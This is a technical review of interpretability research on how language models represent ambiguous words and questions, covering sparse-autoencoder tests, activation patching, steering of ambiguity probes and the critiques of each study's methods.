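The two readings of a garden-path sentence make different next words likely, so a researcher can compare the probabilities a model gives to a comma and to "was". The senses of a word are often harder to tell apart this way. A high probability for "flew" after "bat" would indicate the animal, but "was" and "and" can follow either sense. Most of the research therefore examines the model's internal state at the ambiguous word. "Bat" enters the model as the same token vector in either sense, so any difference between the senses at later layers must come from the context, which in a left-to-right model is the words before "bat".

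### Does each sense have its own feature?

If an SAE separates senses, one feature should be active on "space" in "The astronauts walked in outer space" and a different one in "The space between his teeth". *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,112 pairs of sentences from the Word-in-Context dataset. The sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. The researchers put each sentence and its word into a fixed template and found the SAE feature with the highest activation at that word. Ideally, both sentences in a pair would have the same top feature if and only if the word has the same meaning in both.

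They ran the test on publicly available SAEs for three models:

| Model | Same meaning, same top feature | Different meanings, different top features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 38% | 66% |
| Pythia-70m | 72% | 32% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 74% | 30% | 52% |

Accuracy is the average of the other two columns, apart from rounding, and guessing would give 50%. Even in GPT-2, 62% of different-meaning pairs had the same top feature. In Pythia, 72% of same-meaning pairs and 68% of different-meaning pairs had the same top feature, so the top feature is almost useless for telling the senses apart.

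These low scores don't transfer directly to the features of Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b, the models in which Hanna and Mueller found subject and object detectors. Each score covers one SAE at one layer. The scores also come from words chosen to be single tokens in GPT-2, and other models may split some of them.

The test is also limited because it compares only the top feature in each sentence. Suppose a feature for the word "space" has an activation of 5 in both sentences, while a feature for astronomy has an activation of 2 in the first and 0 in the second. This SAE distinguishes the senses, but the test would count it as a failure. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may reflect something other than meaning, and they suggest comparing all the active features instead.

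The researchers used the logit lens to find out what the top features represent. This method skips the model's remaining layers and converts an internal vector into scores for output tokens. The results for "space" were encouraging. The top feature in the astronaut sentence promoted "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and the top feature in the sentence about teeth promoted "occupied" and "vacated". The other two examples are less clear. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the strongest tokens were "oons" and "istics", which complete "balloons" and "ballistics" and have nothing to do with dancing. For the sentence about someone who saved photographs in a drawer, the tokens included "Cache", which the researchers interpret as saving computer data.

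*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE features in Gemma-2-2b separate concepts better than the model's own neurons. But the concepts were categories such as parts of speech and news topics, not different senses of one word.

### Why better reconstruction need not give cleaner senses

Developers usually judge an SAE by the two goals it is trained on, accurate reconstruction and few active features, neither of which refers to meaning. In the "space" example, the feature for the word itself accounts for most of the activation. A separate feature for each sense would reduce the remaining error slightly, but the SAE might reduce its average error more by using those dictionary entries for something more common.

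Two newer designs are meant to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity: JumpReLU, which transcoders also use, and TopK, which keeps only a fixed number (k) of the highest activations. On Minegishi and colleagues' test, ReLU had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. F1 combines recall (the first score in the table above) with precision, the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same meaning.

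F1 can hide large differences, though. An SAE that always had the same top feature for a word, regardless of its sense, would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. These are the results for three SAEs that the researchers trained on layer 4 of GPT-2 small:

| SAE | Same meaning, same top feature | Different meanings, different top features | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 90% | 41–53% | 0.76 |
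| JumpReLU (one version) | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 0.67 |
| TopK (k = 384) | 62% | 73% | 0.66 |

The middle column is calculated from the other published scores. ReLU has a range because its published accuracy implies 41% and its published F1 implies 53%. JumpReLU and TopK have nearly equal F1 scores, but JumpReLU hardly ever separated two senses. TopK separated them more often than ReLU did, but it also split many uses that have the same meaning. TopK's accuracy works out at about 67%, close to ReLU's 66–72%.

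The results support the claim that a design with a better trade-off can be worse at separating senses. They don't establish that ReLU is the best design for this, partly because the SAEs were not equally sparse. The ReLU version averaged 531 active features, JumpReLU 729 and TopK 383. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have only 768 numbers, so none of these SAEs gives a very compact description of them.

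At layer 4, accuracy rose from 60% with a dictionary 8 times as long as the activation vector to 67% with one 64 times as long, then dropped slightly at 128 times. At layer 6, accuracy was still rising at the largest size.

### Do deeper layers and attention separate the senses?

Minegishi and colleagues also compared SAEs from different parts of GPT-2. From about the sixth of its twelve layers onward, pairs with different meanings had different top features more often than in earlier layers. Within a layer, this happened more often in the attention output than in the MLP output or the residual stream. The researchers conclude that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish senses.

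The conclusion is plausible, especially for attention, because "astronauts" can influence the model's representation of "space" only through attention. But specificity alone is weak evidence for it. The researchers calculated that an SAE with randomly chosen top features would have a specificity of almost 100%, because two random choices would almost never match. It would also misclassify nearly every pair with the same meaning, so its accuracy would be 50%.

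A less consistent SAE can therefore look better at separating senses. SAEs at deeper layers reconstructed the activations less accurately, and the SAE for attention output had a lower F1 than the other two. Both facts are compatible with top features that vary more from sentence to sentence. The results would show that depth and attention help separate senses only if the top feature changed more often between senses without also changing more often within a sense.

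### Following a word through the layers

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) directly compared the states of GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, without an SAE. The test words were homonyms such as "bank" and words such as "mouse", which has acquired a newer, related sense. Each word appeared in at least two sentences, and at every layer the researchers measured the cosine distance between its states in those sentences. This distance is 0 if two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

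For homonyms, the distance was greatest in the middle layers of all three models:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (means) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (medians) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (medians) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Words with a newer sense followed the same pattern. Scott and colleagues also used the logit lens at each layer to measure how much the predicted next words differed between the two contexts. The difference kept growing through the final layers, with the KL divergence in GPT-2 rising from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 in the late ones.

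The researchers conclude that the senses' vectors become more similar while their effects on the prediction become more different. This would matter for search tools, which often treat texts as similar if their vectors have a small cosine distance. It could also explain why Capone and others found earlier that models' ratings of how similar two uses of a word are correlate only weakly with the distances between the models' internal states.

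The late states are closer together than the middle ones, but they are not the closest overall. In GPT-2 and Qwen, the distance was smallest in the early layers, and in Llama it was about equal in the early and late layers. The paper's discussion suggests instead that the late states are the closest.

The two measures also differ in that only the KL divergence depends on the length of the vectors. Suppose a model has only two possible next words and gives them scores of 1 and 0 in one context and 0 and 1 in the other. The cosine distance between the two sets of scores is 1, and the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities is 0.46. If every score is ten times as large, the cosine distance is still 1, but the KL divergence is 10. The residual stream usually grows as each layer adds to it, so the divergence can rise even if the directions don't change.

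A transformer normally rescales its final vector before converting it into scores, which limits this growth. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying the state by the output matrix but don't mention rescaling, and their results suggest that they skipped it. A divergence of 16.5 nats means that the words a model expects in one context are typically about 14 million times less likely in the other. The model's real predictions are unlikely to differ that much, because words such as "and" can follow both kinds of bank.

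### What the test sentences allow

One of the pairs was "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The sentences are identical through "pen", so the model's states at that word are identical at every layer. In all three models, the pair still passed a check that the two contexts lead to different predictions, so the check must have used a later position, such as the end of the sentence. The pair "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing" has the same problem.

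In other sentences, the decisive clue comes after the ambiguous word. "The bank of the river was muddy" makes sense only with a riverbank, but when the model processes "bank", the only earlier word is "The", which gives no evidence for that sense. If the model's state at "bank" differs from its state at the same word in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", this is partly because the preceding words differ.

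Scott and colleagues ran a control experiment on Llama with reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", where "cat" has the same sense in both. The median distances were 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19 in the early, middle and late layers, well below those for homonyms. They take this as evidence that the larger distances for homonyms reflect meaning.

However, the reordered sentences share nearly all their words, while a sentence about a river and one about a deposit share few. A better control would place "bank" in two different sentences about money, like the same-meaning pairs in Minegishi and colleagues' test. Without such a control, the experiment can't separate a change of sense from a change of topic. The control distances also peak in the middle layers, although no word changes its sense, so the peak may be a general pattern in how context affects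 a word.

### What happens when the states are swapped

To find out which states affect the prediction, Scott and colleagues used activation patching. They took the state of the ambiguous word at one layer in one sentence and inserted it at the same position in the other. They then measured how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the state:

| Model (homonyms) | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
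|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The researchers regard the late result as causal evidence that the states still carry the distinction between senses after moving closer together. They illustrate the method with "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", but swapping the states at "bank" would do nothing in these sentences, because the states are identical at that word. The sentences they used in the experiment mostly put the clue first, as in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money".

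The meaning of the late result depends on where the researchers read the prediction. They don't specify this, but they almost certainly read it at the ambiguous word itself. If they had read it at a later word, the swapped state could have influenced the prediction only through attention in the remaining layers. The effect would then have weakened in the late layers and vanished after the last one, but it was strongest there.

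A high overlap is almost inevitable at that position, because the model computes next-token probabilities directly from the final state. Replacing the final state at "bank" with the final state at "cat" from an unrelated sentence would make the model predict exactly what it predicted after "cat". A swap one or two layers earlier leaves little computation that could change the outcome. The 95% overlap would therefore appear for any two words, ambiguous or not, so it is weak evidence about senses.

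The researchers kept only pairs whose top ten predictions overlapped by less than 40% before any swap, so the early swaps may have had little effect. Swaps in the middle layers were more informative, raising the overlap to between 66% and 79%. By the middle layers, the state at the word contains much of what the model will use to predict the next token, and the later layers take relatively little from the rest of the sentence.

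This information includes more than the word's sense. In many pairs, the word also changes its part of speech, as in "The big brown bear catches salmon well" and "She could not bear the heavy weight". A verb is likely after the noun and an object after the verb, so the swap could transfer the prediction by turning a noun into a verb. Choosing a sense here also involves choosing a structure, as with "the warehouse fires". In other pairs, the model has only a weak clue when it reaches the word, such as "blue" or "large" before "pen" in "The blue pen writes very smoothly" and "The large pen holds many pigs".

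A more specific test would use a neutral sentence and measure the prediction a few words after the ambiguous one. For example, a researcher could take the middle-layer state of "bank" from a sentence about a river, substitute it for the state of "bank" in "They stopped at the bank, which was full of", and compare the probabilities of "reeds" and "customers". Both versions of "bank" would be nouns in the same position, and the substituted state could affect the prediction only if the model used information from it when processing later words.

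In another experiment, Scott and colleagues set the residual stream at a single layer to zero. In GPT-2 and Qwen, doing this at a layer in roughly the first half of the network removed nearly all the distance between the senses. In Llama, the distance fell by less than 15%, but the difference between the predictions almost disappeared. The researchers found no clear explanation for this contrast between models in their architectures. Zeroing the whole stream should remove the word's identity and grammar as well as its sense, so the experiment identifies layers that the model needs in general.

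### Words invented to be ambiguous

Researchers can't fully control which senses of a natural word a model has learned or how often each sense appeared in its training data. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, avoided this problem by adding invented ambiguous words to a collection of recipes and a collection of simple children's stories, then training small GPT-2 models on these texts from scratch. In the recipes, for example, they replaced both "cookie" and "wild" with "wilookie", an artificial homonym with two unrelated senses.

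They also replaced words that have similar meanings. "Mango" and "papaya" both became "papango", an artificial hypernym (a general term that covers more specific ones, as "fruit" does). Such a word is underspecified, which means that, like "aunt", it has one meaning but leaves out a detail. The researchers compared the two types of invented word to test whether a model treats a missing detail the same way as a choice between senses. Each model learned between 1 and 50 invented words of one type, which replaced either all or half of the occurrences of the original words.

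To test for disambiguation, the researchers compared sentences like these:

- Neutral: "This is another wilookie, like the other one."
- Clarified: "This is another wilookie, like the other cookie."
- Reference: "This is another cookie, like the other one."

They recorded the state at the end of each sentence and calculated how much the clarification moved it towards the reference:

shift = similarity(clarified, reference) − similarity(neutral, reference)

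If the similarity to the reference is 0.7 for the neutral sentence and 0.9 for the clarified one, the shift is 0.2. Regneri and colleagues averaged the shifts for the two original words, here "cookie" and "wild". Artificial homonyms had a positive shift in the middle layers, while artificial hypernyms had almost none. They conclude that the models resolve a homonym to one sense but don't make a general term more specific. They suggest that filling in a detail may be unnecessary if it doesn't affect the rest of the text.

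However, the similarity could rise even if the model never connected "cookie" with "wilookie". The clarified sentence and the reference both contain "cookie", the neutral sentence doesn't, and the state at the end of the sentence can draw on every earlier word. The state at "wilookie" can't change, because the clarification comes later. A control sentence such as "This is another spoon, like the other cookie" would show how much of the shift comes from the repeated word alone.

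The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the hypernym result. "Papango" may already be so similar to "mango" before the clarification that the similarity has little room to rise. If it starts at 0.95, for example, it can rise by at most 0.05.

The two types of word also differed in how they affected prediction accuracy. Passages with artificial homonyms were harder for the models to predict than unaltered passages. Passages with artificial hypernyms were easier to predict than unaltered ones if the invented word had completely replaced the originals, and about equally hard if half of the originals remained. This suggests that two unrelated senses make prediction harder and a more general meaning doesn't.

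Invented words also allow a more direct test, because the researchers know which original word each "wilookie" replaced and therefore its correct sense. They could compare the model's states at "wilookie" where it replaced "cookie" with those where it replaced "wild", using only sentences in which the clue comes before the word. The difference would have to be larger than that between two uses with the same sense.

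### "Bat" in an image generator

An attribution graph can tell us more than a distance between states because it identifies the features that favour each sense. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds such graphs for "bat" in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images rather than text from a written prompt. The model also has no causal mask, so its state at "bat" can reflect later words, as in "a bat flying at night". Because of these differences, the results can't establish how GPT-2 or Gemma would process the same word.

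FLUX turns random noise into an image, here in four steps. At each step, it processes one set of vectors for the prompt and another for the image, and attention passes information between them. Mazur and colleagues replaced MLPs in the first part of the network with transcoders, then traced which earlier features contribute to a "baseball bat" feature in the prompt vectors.

The contributing features depended on the context. The graph contained features for wings, Batman and darkness when prompts were about the animal, and features for sport and equipment when they were about baseball. With the ambiguous prompt "a bat", features for the animal, baseball and parties were all active, but the model drew a flying bat in all five images, even though each started from different random noise. Features for a second sense can therefore be active without visibly affecting the output.

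The researchers then tried to bring out the weaker sense. They chose five features that respond to words such as "baseball", "batter" and "glove" and multiplied their activations by 30 or 100. At each strength, they generated three images for each of ten prompts, and annotators judged the images without knowing which features had been changed. The baseball sense appeared in 10 of the 30 images (33%) at the lower strength and 21 (70%) at the higher one. With the prompt "a bat", the lower strength often produced a baseball bat next to the animal. At the higher strength, a baseball player replaced the animal in most images.

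Multiplying an activation of zero leaves it at zero, so the effect confirms that at least some of the baseball features were already active. It doesn't show how much they contributed at their usual strength, since activations 30 or 100 times higher may have effects that the model never produces on its own. Hanna and Mueller's clamping experiments raise the same concern, though with less extreme values.

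The graph also revealed two groups of features that do different jobs. One group is active on the words "baseball bat", and the other, which includes the five features above, responds to related words such as "glove". Mazur and colleagues suppressed each group by multiplying its activations by −15, using 16 prompts and three images per prompt:

| Result | Features for "baseball bat" suppressed | Features for related words suppressed |
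|---|---|---|
| The object keeps its shape but is no longer recognisable as a bat | 27.1% | 87.5% |
| Another object replaces it, or it disappears | 45.8% | 6.3% |

Without the features for related words, the model usually treated the bat as a plain wooden stick. A search limited to features active on "baseball bat" would have missed these features, but the attribution graph included them because it traces influence from other positions. This suggests that researchers looking for the source of an ambiguous word's sense should look beyond the model's state at that word. Like most attribution graphs, however, this one doesn't show why the model attends to the related words.

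### Beyond single words

Some ambiguities concern what a phrase refers to or how its parts combine. "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" could mean that one person has all the accidents or that many people do, an ambiguity of what linguists call quantifier scope. Regneri and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle in which language models detected missing information about scope and partly resolved it. This finding is about the models' behaviour and doesn't identify the features or attention heads involved.

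Experiments on internal states have included figurative uses, but only of single words. Scott and colleagues' word list includes slang such as "the bomb" for something excellent and "cap" for a lie. These words belonged to the group whose states differed most in the middle layers, and again it is unclear whether the difference reflects sense or topic. The researchers leave open whether their results extend to ambiguities of structure, reference or implied meaning, and suggest tracing the features responsible as a next step.

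Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, studied a problem closer to reference than to word sense. "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or France" sounds redundant on its own. It sounds natural if the text has already said that Maria will study either physics, in France or Spain, or math, in Germany or France, because the two mentions of France then belong to different plans. In a completion task, 72.3% of people repeated the country after a context like this, and 28.2% did after a simple list of countries. Language models with more than about 400 million parameters generally showed the same contrast.

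The researchers used activation patching to test whether a model's state at each "France" encodes which plan that mention belongs to. They added an ambiguous sentence, "She will go to France", and replaced the state at its last word with the state from one of the two earlier mentions. The state from the physics plan made "physics" a more likely continuation, and the state from the math plan did the same for "math". Both states come from the same word with the same basic meaning, so the difference must come from the context. The sentences named the other country in each plan before "France", so the necessary information was already available to the model when it reached that word.

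Boguraev and colleagues attribute the repetition itself to induction heads, attention heads that copy material from earlier in the text. They say these heads copy "France" when the word's state fits the current plan, and don't copy it when the repetition would be redundant. They identify the type of attention head and the information it uses, but they don't break the states down into features. Tracing the query and key features, as Kamath and colleagues did for "Aunt Sally", could show why a head copies one "France" rather than the other.

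The same kind of patching could test how models resolve pronouns. In "Anna called Maria because she", the pronoun can refer to either woman. A researcher could insert the state at "she" from a sentence where it can refer to only one person, then measure which name the model gives when it later has to identify "she". Quantifier scope is harder to test this way because the ambiguity isn't tied to one word, but the next sentence can reveal the reading. After "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", a continuation such as "He must be exhausted" fits only the reading in which the same person is in every accident.

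## Can a model tell that its input is ambiguous?

"I used to be a banker, but I lost interest" is a pun on two senses of "interest". Anyone who gets the joke has both senses in mind and notices that there are two. In a language model, features for money and for curiosity might both be active at "interest", just as Pythia's subject and object detectors might both be active at "bill", without anything in the model representing that they compete. To recognize the ambiguity, the model would also need a state that responds to the presence of two readings, whatever they are. That state should occur for both "interest" and "signed the bill".

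A model with such a state could use it to explain the pun, or to respond to "Where is the bank?" by asking which kind of bank the user means. Without it, the model would continue with whichever reading had more weight.

### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

A model's replies are a poor guide to whether it recognises ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a general-knowledge dataset. Annotators had marked 575 of these questions as ambiguous. Most models labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous questions correctly when asked to judge them, but the models nearly always answered without seeking clarification when asked for an answer. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

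The title suggests that the models know a question is ambiguous without showing it, but it is doubtful that they know, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that calls 70% of ambiguous questions and 60% of clear ones ambiguous can barely tell them apart. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, classifying about 90% of clear questions correctly but only 15–27% of ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made models more likely to call a question clear, although a passage can't show which meaning the user intended.

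A model that doesn't ask for clarification may still have noticed the ambiguity. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people working together on a task rarely ask about ambiguous wording and tend to act on an assumption instead. Other researchers have therefore looked in models' internal states for signs that they recognize ambiguity.

### A signal in one to three neurons

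In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) studied three chat models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B). They paired ambiguous questions with clearer rewrites. From AmbigQA, for example, they took "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" and a version that specifies the NBA. From SituatedQA, where the missing detail is a time or place, they took "Who was the president in 1989?" and a version that adds "in Russia".

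For each question, they averaged the residual stream over all tokens at layer 14 and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of question apart. They call each number in the averaged vector a neuron, although it is a coordinate of the residual stream and not one of the MLP's units. They ranked the coordinates by their weight in the probe, added random noise to the top few, and selected the set whose disturbance reduced accuracy most. This left one coordinate in Mistral, one in Gemma and three in Llama. New probes that used only these coordinates did almost as well as the full ones on AmbigQA:

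| Model | Coordinates selected | Accuracy with these alone | Accuracy with all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 92.0% | 95.3% |

On SituatedQA, the small probes reached 92–97%. The search selected the same coordinates on both datasets, and probes trained on one dataset also worked on the other. Methods that prompted the same models scored only 47–60%.

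### What steering the neurons changes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models use these coordinates by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it ran, a method called steering. They derived the vector from 100 clear questions and 100 ambiguous ones that the model had declined to answer or had asked about. They then applied it to 500 ambiguous questions that the model had answered directly.

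Steering only the selected coordinates made Llama abstain on 52.0% of the AmbigQA questions, Mistral on 18.0% and Gemma on 13.2%. Steering the whole vector raised these figures to 62.8%, 68.8% and 53.6%. Reversing the vector on questions where the models had originally abstained produced direct answers in 56.2%, 20.2% and 18.4% of cases.

The published examples cast doubt on whether the new answers reflect awareness of ambiguity. When asked who has won the most men's world cups, Mistral first answered Brazil, then after steering replied that it depends on the context, which is reasonable because the question doesn't name the sport. But Gemma replied that it had no access to real-time information when asked for the current prime minister of Iraq, and Llama replied that it couldn't search for a video on YouTube. These are refusals for lack of information, and the language model that judged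 the responses had instructions to accept them.

The steering vector may well contain a tendency to refuse, because the two sets of questions used to build it differ both in ambiguity and in how the model responded. The researchers also added a suffix to each question to reinforce the intended style of response. Applying the vector to clear questions would show whether the model starts refusing those too. Zhang and colleagues ran only their small probes, without steering, on 1,000 mostly clear questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, and the probes labelled 89–98% of them clear.

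### Could the probe be measuring length?

The clear questions are usually longer than the ambiguous ones because the rewrites add detail. This difference in length matters more because the probe uses the state averaged over the whole question rather than the state at a single token.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few coordinates take values that can be thousands of times the typical size at the first token and at some punctuation marks and minor words. These values stay nearly constant whatever the input. In Mistral-7B, they occur in coordinate 2070, which is also the single coordinate, out of 4,096, that Zhang and colleagues selected in Mistral.

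Averaging could turn such a constant into a measure of length. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, found that when a Mistral prompt begins with the usual start marker, the marker has the massive activation and the first full stop loses its own. If the marker's value is M, the other values in that coordinate are negligible, and the prompt has T tokens, then

average ≈ M / T

If M is 300, the average is 30 for a ten-token question and 20 for a fifteen-token one. A probe with a threshold of 25 would sort questions by length alone.

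In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) replaced these values with their means in Mistral-7B-v0.3, the base version of the model that Zhang and colleagues used. The model predicted text exactly as well as before, so the values carry almost no information about the input. But setting them to zero ruined its predictions. Steering such a coordinate could therefore change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

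Length would also explain several other results. The rewrites in both datasets add detail, so a probe that relies on length would transfer from one to the other. Probe accuracy levelled off before layer 5 in all three models, which is early for a judgment about what a question could mean. The TriviaQA result fits too, if quiz questions tend to be as detailed as the rewrites.

This remains a hypothesis. Sun and colleagues examined an earlier version of Mistral-7B, although they found that chat training left massive activations largely in place. Some ambiguous questions are long and some clear ones short, so length alone might not reach 90%. Training a classifier on only the number of tokens would test this. Another test would be to lengthen the ambiguous questions with irrelevant words, as in "Who, according to the official records, was the president in 1989?". The three Llama coordinates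 also need checking, because Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

A later study of probes for true and false claims, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), ran into a similar problem. When two versions of a claim differed only at the end, averaging the model's states over tokens divided the difference between the versions by the claim's length. The study therefore used the final token's state and recommends that others check for this problem.

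### A direction for ambiguity

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, do not average over tokens. They used 1,133 sentence pairs, each pairing an ambiguous sentence with a clear version that changes as little as possible. "John and Anna are married" becomes either "John and Anna are both married" or "John and Anna are married to each other". The pairs cover four kinds of ambiguity unevenly, with 621 pragmatic pairs and only 95 syntactic ones. One pragmatic example is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", which can express worry or break bad news.

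The researchers put each sentence into a prompt that asks whether it is ambiguous, and recorded the state h near the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer "Yes" or "No". For each kind of ambiguity, the direction is the average difference within the training pairs:

v = average of [ h(ambiguous sentence) − h(clear version) ]

To steer, they add v to the state or subtract it, scaled to a chosen percentage of the state's usual length.

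The direction v might only represent the word "Yes", which is the right answer for every ambiguous sentence. To check this, the researchers measured the preference for "Yes" as log P(Yes) − log P(No), and calculated how much higher it was when they added v than when they subtracted it. The selectivity of v is this effect on ambiguous sentences minus the effect on their clear versions. For example, if the effect is 1.5 on ambiguous sentences and 1.2 on clear ones, selectivity is 0.3. A direction that only promotes "Yes" should affect both about equally and score near zero.

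Selectivity was highest in the lower-middle layers of most models, but the researchers call the effect weak. They also chose the layer where selectivity was highest, which tends to exaggerate the effect. A simple further control would be to reverse the question, so that "Yes" means the sentence is clear, and check whether the same direction then promotes "No".

The researchers also tested steering on longer answers. One prompt asked when the current Dalai Lama was born and invited the model to mention any ambiguity. Without steering, the model said there was none and gave 1935 with a confidence of 5 out of 5. When the researchers added the direction, the model called the question slightly ambiguous and lowered its confidence to 4, but it justified this by inventing a 15th Dalai Lama, born in 1965. When they subtracted the direction, the model again said the question was not ambiguous.

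Adding the direction made the model offer an alternative reading where none existed. A model that recognised ambiguity better would find more readings in ambiguous sentences and no extra ones in clear sentences. In this example, the direction seems to push the model to talk about ambiguity regardless of the input.

### Effects on confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Nikas and colleagues expected steering with ambiguity directions to improve calibration, because a model should be less confident when a question has several readings. Steering improved calibration only sporadically across seven models.

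They then developed DART, a method of fine-tuning that penalises changes to the model's states outside the four ambiguity directions:

loss = (1 − λ) · error on the answer + λ · (size of the change outside the directions)²

Here λ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so the penalty matters most on questions it already answers well. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, where lower calibration error is better and a higher answer score means more overlap with the reference answers:

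| Method | Calibration error | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. The training data listed a separate answer for each reading of an ambiguous question, so even ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to spread its probability over several answers. The most useful control is random directions, and replacing them with ambiguity directions lowered the error by 0.046, about a tenth of the total reduction. The ambiguity directions seem to contain something relevant to confidence, but this result doesn't establish that it is ambiguity.

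The steering results are harder to interpret. On all three test sets, the best setting for this model added a vector twice as long as its usual state. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the best direction was the one for scope ambiguity, as in "The novel has not been banned in many schools", although few exam questions depend on scope. The original model was overconfident, so almost any disturbance that evened out its probabilities could have improved calibration. A more specific test would check whether steering lowers confidence more on ambiguous questions than on clear ones that the model gets wrong equally often.

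### Ambiguity, difficulty or uncertainty?

Ambiguous questions are also harder to answer. The models that Su and Cardie tested answered 46% of them correctly on average, compared with 54% of the clear ones. A signal that tracks the chance of a wrong answer would therefore separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. Nikas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not distinguish ambiguity from uncertainty or difficulty.

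TriviaQA offers a partial control for difficulty. Zhang and colleagues' probes labelled nearly all of its questions clear, even though some are probably too hard for models of this size. The control would be stronger if the researchers had reported results separately for questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly.

Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, controlled for sentence style by changing single words. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" is ambiguous because either could have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" preserves the ambiguity, whereas "book" removes it for practical purposes. When asked to judge such sentences, four models with about 7 billion parameters were only 36–53% accurate on the syntactic set. But probes at the last noun reached at least 90% accuracy from layer 5 onward in Llama-3 and Gemma, the two models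 whose probe results the paper shows.

These probes avoid the length problem, but the researchers trained and tested them only on 142 variants of this one sentence, so a probe at the last noun could succeed by recognising words for things that people look through. Probes at the first noun and verb also reached 60–70% accuracy, although the causal mask hides the last noun from those positions. Some of the accuracy must therefore come from other differences between the sentences or from unequal numbers of ambiguous and clear ones. The researchers found no single direction for ambiguity and suspect that the models had partly memorised the original sentence, which is a textbook example.

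A fuller test would vary ambiguity and difficulty independently. "Who played the Joker?" is ambiguous, but a model may be able to name the actor for every film. A small model may be unable to answer "What was the population of Luxembourg in 1989?", even though the question is clear. A signal for ambiguity should be strong for the first question and weak for the second, and a signal for difficulty should do the reverse.

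### Ambiguous for which model?

This comparison depends on what each model can answer, and *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a question is ambiguous should depend on that too. The paper's example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model trained on little about older films may be able to give only one of them.

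Tang and colleagues therefore count the correct answers that a particular model can give. If there are none, the model should abstain. If there is one, it should answer, and if there are two or more, it should ask which one the user wants. Readings that lead to the same answer count as one, so the model needn't ask about a difference that wouldn't affect its reply.

To estimate the number, the researchers ask the model for all plausible answers and have it write a clarified question for each. They then put each clarified question to the model several times and keep the answers it reliably repeats. This method identified the set of available answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Most earlier methods for detecting ambiguity performed close to chance when the researchers judged them by what each model could answer.

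Zhang and colleagues' labels describe ambiguity in the world, and their probes predicted these labels with over 90% accuracy in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Models of this size probably can't answer every reading of every question. If the probes detect more than length, they may detect that a question lacks a place or date rather than that the model has two competing answers.

Detecting a missing detail can still be useful when a model has none of the answers. It can reply "Which country?" to a question about the president in 1989, which helps especially if it can then look up the answer. Under Tang and colleagues' rule, a model that has only the 2016 answer should reply "Scarlett Johansson", even to someone asking about the 1967 film. They acknowledge that their definition leaves out readings a model can identify but not answer. It also leaves out purely linguistic ambiguity, as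 in "John and Anna are married", where there is no question to answer.

### From readings to a signal

None of these studies traces a path from the features for particular readings to a signal of ambiguity. They compare the model's states on sentences that people have labelled, so they can't show whether any difference arises because two readings are active.

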